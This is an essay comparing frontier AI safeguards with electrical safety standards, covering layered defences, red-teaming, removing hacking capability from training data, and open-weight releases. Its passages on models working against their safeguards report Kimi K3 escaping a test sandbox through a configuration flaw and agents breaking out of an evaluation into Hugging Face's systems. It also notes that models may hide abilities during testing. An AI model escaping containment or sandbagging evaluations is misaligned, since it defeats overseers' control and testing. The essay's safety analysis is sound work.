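On 30 November, Amodei announced two separate delays. Anthropic is pausing general releases until its filters against misuse improve. It has also put off the start of its next model's main training run by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of its weights and the alignment of its models.

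Amodei said that no specific security incident or concern prompted Anthropic's training delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He also said that he might extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

The two delays cover safeguards that depend on one another. A stolen copy runs without the filters, so the filters' value depends partly on the security of the weights. Working on both at once is more sensible than perfecting one. The announcement shows that a leading developer considered its filters inadequate for its next models, but it is weak evidence about joint failure because it doesn't show how often an attack that gets past the filters also gets past every other safeguard.

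### What outside assessors may publish

The Sioux City report is useful partly because the NTSB did not need anyone's permission to publish it. The NTSB is an independent federal agency that investigates accidents under an act of Congress and makes its findings public. The report names the manufacturer, the airline and the workshop, and gives the date of each inspection.

AI developers have begun to give outside evaluators access by agreement. Amodei wants legislation to require embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access like its employees'. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff such access. The company cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI described a similar scheme with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce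 and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

METR is willing to publish findings that are awkward for a developer. In early November it estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic's research threshold is a doubling, and Mowshowitz cited METR's estimate when he objected to the judgement that Mythos 5.2 had not reached that threshold.

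Some redaction is justified, because publishing the kinds of request that get past both a classifier and a model's refusals would help attackers, whereas publishing the route of a hydraulic pipe does not make an engine more likely to hit it. But the same details would let other engineers check whether two safeguards share a weakness. An assessor could avoid much of this conflict by publishing how many attacks got past each safeguard and how many got past both, while keeping the attacks confidential. Anthropic's and OpenAI's agreements allow assessors to publish these figures if their scope includes measuring them and the company does not treat the results as confidential.

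## Where the comparison with energy classes holds and where it fails

If assessors published how many attacks get past each safeguard and how many get past both, regulators could write a rule for AI like the one for phone chargers, requiring two safeguards or one reinforced safeguard above a certain threshold. Whether the rule would make sense depends on how closely a capable model resembles a dangerous energy source.

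| IEC 62368-1 | AI frameworks | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Energy source | Model | A voltage has the same effect whatever the user wants, while a model responds to requests |
| Energy class | Capability threshold | One set of limits applies to every manufacturer, while each developer sets its own thresholds |
| Body part | Society | A shock usually injures one person |
| Ordinary or skilled person | Public or vetted user | Skill protects the technician, while vetting protects other people |
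| Safety interlock | Capability removal | An interlock acts when someone opens the cover, while developers remove a capability before release |
| Type test | Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses | Any laboratory can repeat a type test, while red-teaming depends on the testers' skill |
| Earthing in the building | Outside controls, such as checks on sales of reagents | Little, because the maker controls neither |

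### Vetted access and skilled persons

Clause 4.3 lets technicians rely on their skill for protection near a class 3 source that an ordinary person must not be able to reach. Vetted access similarly lets approved users past safeguards that stay in place for the public.

The Bureau of Indian Standards text does not count ordinary people as instructed persons just because they have been given a warning. By the same reasoning, members of the public should not count as vetted users just because they have accepted an AI developer's terms of use. The text also notes that Germany sets legal requirements for instructed and skilled persons, and that Australia may require a licence for their work. AI developers, by contrast, mostly decide for themselves which users to trust.

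The comparison is weaker when it comes to who gets hurt. A technician's skill protects the technician, who wants to avoid injury. A vetted customer who wants to make a weapon endangers other people, and more so if the customer is an expert. Vetting therefore has to assess intentions as well as competence, which makes it more like the rules on who may buy explosives.

### Lowering a model's class

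An engineer's first choice is to limit a source to class 1, so that it needs no safeguard. An AI developer can try something similar by removing dangerous knowledge from the training data. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, reported the company's announcement in October.

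Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed its model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody was training it to hack. The company traced the ability to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in a later stage of training. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

Moonshot then compared versions of the model with and without the removal. Its test used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to gain the ability to run any code on the target. The version without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81%.

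The removal doubled the model's failure rate on the tasks, from 9.5% to 19%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had failed 66.7% of them, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The removal therefore undid about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3.

The same percentage cut in voltage would reduce a 230 V supply to about 206 V, which is still more than four times the ES2 limit. Test scores measure danger less directly than voltage does, and nobody has set class limits for this test, so we cannot tell whether removing the data changed the model's class. A rule that gave credit for removing data without checking how much ability remained could treat a model as safe even though it kept most of the ability the rule was meant to limit.

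Removing data is also permanent, unlike an interlock. Anthropic's practice of passing risky requests to an older model is closer to an interlock, because it reduces capability only when a classifier detects danger. The standard's annex on interlocks has separate clauses on overrides and on failing safely. Developers could likewise ask who can switch off a classifier and which model handles requests if it crashes.

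### Capability is harder to measure than voltage

Two laboratories that measure the same circuit should get nearly the same voltage, but Kimi K3 got very different results on two tests of hacking ability. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the results of British and American government tests using a benchmark called ExploitBench. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Kimi K3 failed to run arbitrary code on any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable proprietary models succeeded on an average of 20. Yet Kimi K3 solved a third of the tasks in Moonshot's test, which required the same outcome on different software.

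Both results can be correct, because the tasks differed. A capability score means little without a description of the test. A score of zero is weak evidence that the ability is absent, because a model that succeeded on 7% of such tasks would fail all 41 about one time in twenty. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the government testers' overall estimate had a wider margin of error for Kimi K3 than for other models, because it relied on ExploitBench alone.

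Tests can also underestimate a model's capabilities for reasons that have no electrical counterpart. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that these capabilities depend on how people prompt the model and which tools they connect to it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, another version of their assessment of twelve companies, warn that a model might conceal a dangerous ability during testing, which a circuit cannot do.

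The electrical standard lets manufacturers handle doubt by declaring a source to be in a higher class than its measurements require. AI developers did much the same in 2025 when they applied stronger safeguards to models that might have crossed a threshold. Uncertain measurements are therefore a reason to lower thresholds rather than abandon them. However, a developer has no reason to add such a margin for an ability it has not thought to test.

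### A model can gain abilities after testing

Finding a better way to use a charger does not raise its output, but a model can become more capable when someone gives it new tools or trains it further. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more training. About three months after the government assessment, that training had raised the score on Moonshot's hacking test from 33.3% to 81%, even with the security material removed.

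The increase can also be a side effect. The Chinese developer Z.ai set out to build a better coding model, GLM-5.3, which also turned out to be very good at finding security flaws. A developer that tests only for the abilities it is trying to improve might miss such a change.

Engineers already allow for some change, because they classify an energy source by the highest level it could reach, including after a fault. Similarly, a developer could classify a model by what it can do with the best available tools and a reasonable amount of further training.

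If a manufacturer uses a component outside its rated limits, the standard also requires the laboratory to test it under the conditions inside the finished product. By analogy, a company that connects a model to laboratory robots would have to test the two together, even if the developer had already tested the model alone.

A circuit has a limited number of components that a tester can short-circuit, but nobody can list the tools that people will build for a model next year. A model's classification therefore needs an expiry date. Anthropic's practice of reporting on risk every three to six months is closer to this than testing once before release.

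### An attacker searches for weaknesses

The electrical standard assumes that nobody will deliberately create a dangerous condition. AI developers cannot assume this, so Ee and colleagues prefer cybersecurity to nuclear power as a model for AI safety. They cite the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers linked to Russia got into 18,000 companies through a software supplier's updates, which companies normally install to stay safe.

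Some engineering standards cover deliberate attack. For example, testing laboratories rate safes by how long they resist a skilled person with specified tools. A rule for AI could specify the testers' expertise, their time and how much they are allowed to know about the safeguards. Although testers vary more than tools do, this would make red-teaming results easier to compare.

A burglar who learns to open one kind of safe still has to break into each one, whereas someone who finds a jailbreak can post it online for strangers to copy. But an AI developer can update every copy of a model on its own servers within hours of learning about an attack, which a safe-maker cannot do with its safes. The speed of detection and repair may therefore matter as much as how long the safeguard held out, but a type test doesn't measure how quickly either happens.

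### A model may work against its safeguards

Energy can damage the safeguard that contains it, as when a hot component softens the plastic around it. Engineers deal with this by choosing materials that can withstand the energy source. But an AI agent pursuing a task may do something like searching for the weakest point in its safeguards, which heat does not do.

OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) records that the model escaped a sealed test environment by exploiting a configuration flaw and reached the internet. Constantin reports that it was looking for the answers to a benchmark. It did no direct harm. In a more serious case, agents that OpenAI was evaluating left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

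Stelling and colleagues list three kinds of argument that developers use to show that a model is safe: that it lacks the dangerous ability, that safeguards prevent harm even though it has the ability, and that it is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. The first corresponds to a class 1 source in electrical safety, and the second to good insulation. The third has no electrical counterpart, because a voltage has no tendencies for an engineer to train or assess.

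A developer can avoid relying on the third argument by designing the safeguards as if the model were an attacker. The single-fault principle helps with this. One configuration error let Kimi K3 reach the internet, and any other safeguards the testers had failed to contain it. Computers with no physical connection to the internet would have blocked that route despite the error. With safeguards designed for an attacker, safety no longer depends on the model's good behaviour, though resistance to attack is still difficult to measure.

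### Released weights leave most safeguards behind

Publishing a model's weights removes the same safeguards as stealing them, but does so for anyone with enough computing power to run the model. Forkast describes how users could also remove the model's remaining safeguards and run it on offline computers. Kimi K3 had little to remove, since NIST reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations during the tests.

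Safeguards complicate comparisons between open and closed models. The government testers switched off the system-level safeguards on the closed American models to measure what those models could do, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. For an open model, the score without safeguards roughly indicates the capability a determined user will have.

Publishing the weights of a dangerous model is like selling a class 3 electrical source without its case. Applied literally, the standard's principle would allow a developer to publish weights only if the model stayed below the threshold after someone had removed every removable safeguard. Removing data from the training set would still count as a safeguard because the published model would have the same gaps in its knowledge, although someone with the missing data could try to train the ability back in.

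Moonshot defends its release on other grounds, arguing that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review, and that capabilities should spread gradually. It also aims to keep its open models from extending the frontier of hacking ability, and it judges Kimi K3.1 Pro to be less capable at hacking than closed models that the public has had for at least three months.

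The electrical standard assumes that some safeguards outside the equipment, such as earthing, are in place and working. Similarly, an open model enters a better-protected world if defenders have already used stronger closed models to find and repair flaws. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights because of the cybersecurity risk, and a delay can give defenders time to do that work.

This argument is more convincing for hacking than for biology. A software company can fix a flaw and send the fix to millions of computers, but nobody can do the same for human bodies. Moonshot's standard is also relative, so the permitted level of danger rises whenever closed models improve, whereas the ES2 limit stays at 50 V whatever other manufacturers sell. A manufacturer can also recall faulty chargers, but Constantin notes that developers cannot recall open models once people have downloaded them.

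### The harm may reach millions

The highest energy class covers harm ranging from minor injury to death, but generally to people close to the equipment. A model that helped someone start a pandemic could harm people who had never used it.

Larger harm is partly a reason for a stricter rule, as it already is in spaceflight and aviation. Regulators can add higher classes for AI and set stricter requirements for each.

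It is harder to replace what engineers learn from accidents. Suppose 100 million chargers each have a one-in-a-million chance of injuring someone in a year. About 100 people would be injured each year, and investigators could look for a pattern. Now suppose a single AI system has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing an accident that injures a million people. The average is also 100 injuries a year, but there is a 99% chance that a century will pass without an accident. A clean record would therefore be very weak evidence that the safeguards were adequate.

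Stelling and colleagues similarly argue that irreversible or global harm would remove the feedback that allowed other industries to improve gradually. Near misses can provide some of that feedback. For example, Kimi K3's escape from its test environment exposed a real weakness without causing direct harm.

### Whether an AI safeguard could count as reinforced

A reinforced safeguard must work in normal use and "in the event of a single fault condition elsewhere in the equipment". An equivalent AI safeguard would have to keep working after any other part of the system failed, for example after an attacker defeated the model's refusals or stole a vetted customer's password.

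A classifier on the developer's servers might meet this requirement against misuse by customers, but it could not against theft of the weights. A claim that a safeguard is reinforced, like a claim of independence, must therefore specify the danger.

Capability removal is the most promising candidate for a reinforced safeguard, because the model still lacks the ability after someone steals the weights or gets past the classifier. But the removal has to go far enough, and users must not be able to restore the ability easily through further training or a search tool. Moonshot's removal left a score of 81%, so it would be hard to call reinforced.

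A test for a reinforced classifier could borrow from the tests for insulation:

1. Replace the model with a version that never refuses, so that the classifier has to stop every harmful answer without help.
2. Disable or misconfigure each of the other safeguards in turn, and check that the classifier still works.
3. If the classifier combines several models, remove each one and repeat the test, as laboratories do with separable sheets of insulation.
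4. Require a much lower miss rate than for an ordinary classifier.
5. Let skilled attackers who know how the classifier works try to get past it, and repeat the whole test after every significant update.

The miss rate in step 4 should match what two independent safeguards would achieve. If an ordinary classifier is allowed to miss 1% of harmful requests, a reinforced one should miss no more than 0.01%. To show this with 95% confidence, the reinforced classifier would have to catch about 30,000 harmful requests without a miss, which is feasible with automated testing. But the result would apply only to requests like those in the test, so the attackers in step 5 could still find a kind that always gets through.

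Reinforced insulation is exempt from fault analysis, and engineers have decades of experience with plastic and air gaps to support that exemption. A new classifier has no such record, so it should probably not get the same exemption even if it passed its tests. That lack of experience is a reason to keep a second safeguard behind it.

The electrical standard also contains an exception that AI developers should not copy. If full protection would stop a product from working, a warning can sometimes count as a reinforced safeguard, as with the hot parts of an office photocopier. AI classifiers also interfere with useful work, so developers would have a strong incentive to claim the same exception. A warning can help people avoid burns, but it does not stop someone who wants to cause harm.

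### The case for numerical rules

A numerical rule could require a certain number of safeguards, as IEC 62368-1 does, or limit how much harm may get past all of them, as LOPA does. Supporters of engineering methods for AI mostly argue for the second. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) observes that safety-critical industries have refined their risk management over decades, while AI developers have applied few of the same principles.

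Stelling and colleagues, who base their criteria on that framework, explain how a company would set the numbers. The company first states the greatest risk it will accept, as a probability and severity of harm. It then sets thresholds in pairs, one for a sign of danger and one for how well the safeguards must work if that sign appears. For example, if a model solved more than half of a set of hacking tasks, the company might have to show that skilled testers got past its safeguards in fewer than one attempt in 1,000. The company would have to justify each pair by analysing how the harm could happen, add a safety margin, and pause if it could not meet the requirement.

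A stated limit helps outsiders hold a company to account. If the company raises its limit from one in 1,000 to one in 100, everyone can see the change, whereas its interpretation of "acceptable" risk can shift without any edit to the document. All twelve companies in the assessment scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate.

Requiring a set number of safeguards has a different advantage, which is that nobody has to estimate a probability. Ziosi and colleagues give "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a safety goal. A developer can check its design against such a goal without knowing how often each safeguard fails. The goal also limits the damage from optimistic estimates, as the single-failure rule does in aviation.

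### The case against counting safeguards

Leveson and Thomas (2018) challenge the methods behind both kinds of rule in their handbook on STPA, a way of analysing hazards that treats a system as a whole. They argue that engineers can study parts separately and combine the results only under certain assumptions. AI safeguards may violate all of them:

| Assumption | How a stack of AI safeguards may violate it |
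|---|---|
| Each part works independently | Yang's model judges often missed the same dangerous actions |
| Parts behave the same alone as together | Alotaibi and Ahmed's full stack refused harmless requests that no safeguard had refused alone |
| There are no feedback loops | A developer may retrain a classifier on data from its monitoring |
| Engineers can examine interactions in pairs | Three safeguards can fail together too often even if every pair is independent |

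Leveson and Thomas add that a probability of failure can be calculated only if failures are random, and that software and human failures are not. They describe a battery whose manufacturer had calculated that its cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. In one aircraft, the malfunction also shut down the unit that powered the smoke-removal system, so the crew lost that safeguard when they needed it.

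In other accidents, no part fails. Thrust reversers slow a plane after landing, and a safeguard prevents pilots from using them in the air. In 2012 a Tupolev touched down in Moscow so softly that the switches on its wheels did not register the landing, and the safeguard therefore kept the reversers from deploying. The pilots expected them to deploy and increased engine power to stop faster. The plane sped up instead and hit an embankment, so a safeguard that an inspector would have counted as an improvement contributed to the accident.

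Ee and colleagues object specifically to copying the rules for nuclear plants. Reactors come in a few well-understood designs, their accidents tend to follow a familiar course, and operators can make them safer by shutting them down. AI systems vary more, fail in more ways and change faster. Spare copies are less useful for software, as the loss of Ariane 5 showed, and it is harder to estimate how often a software safeguard will fail.

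Ee and colleagues prefer to define the outcomes an organisation must achieve, partly to avoid "checklist compliance". They still recommend several independent measures for the most important safety activities. They object mainly to taking the list of safeguards from another industry.

These criticisms are strongest against a rule that only requires a certain number of safeguards, because a developer could satisfy it with safeguards that miss the same attacks or interfere with one another. The criticisms also apply to a limit on failures if a company shows compliance by multiplying the safeguards' separate failure rates. They are weaker against a limit on how many attacks get past all the safeguards together, because testers can measure that directly, including the effects of any interactions.

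A measured limit still covers only the attacks and conditions that the testers tried. The Tupolev's safeguard could have passed every test that used a normal landing. Leveson and Thomas's method could help by identifying unsafe interactions that testers should include. They report that in comparisons with older methods it found all the same accident scenarios and many more. A regulator could require this kind of analysis to help make the tests realistic, along with a numerical limit to define how much risk is too much.

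Regulators would still have to choose the number. Ziosi and colleagues distinguish problems that arise because experts disagree from those where experts agree but companies do not act. A numerical rule suits the second kind. For the first, any number would be partly arbitrary, and a regulator might do better to start by requiring companies to measure and report their joint miss rates. The electrical standard has a similar provision for unfamiliar technology that its specific requirements do not cover. The equipment must provide at least the standard's general level of protection, and someone should promptly tell the committee that a new rule may be necessary.
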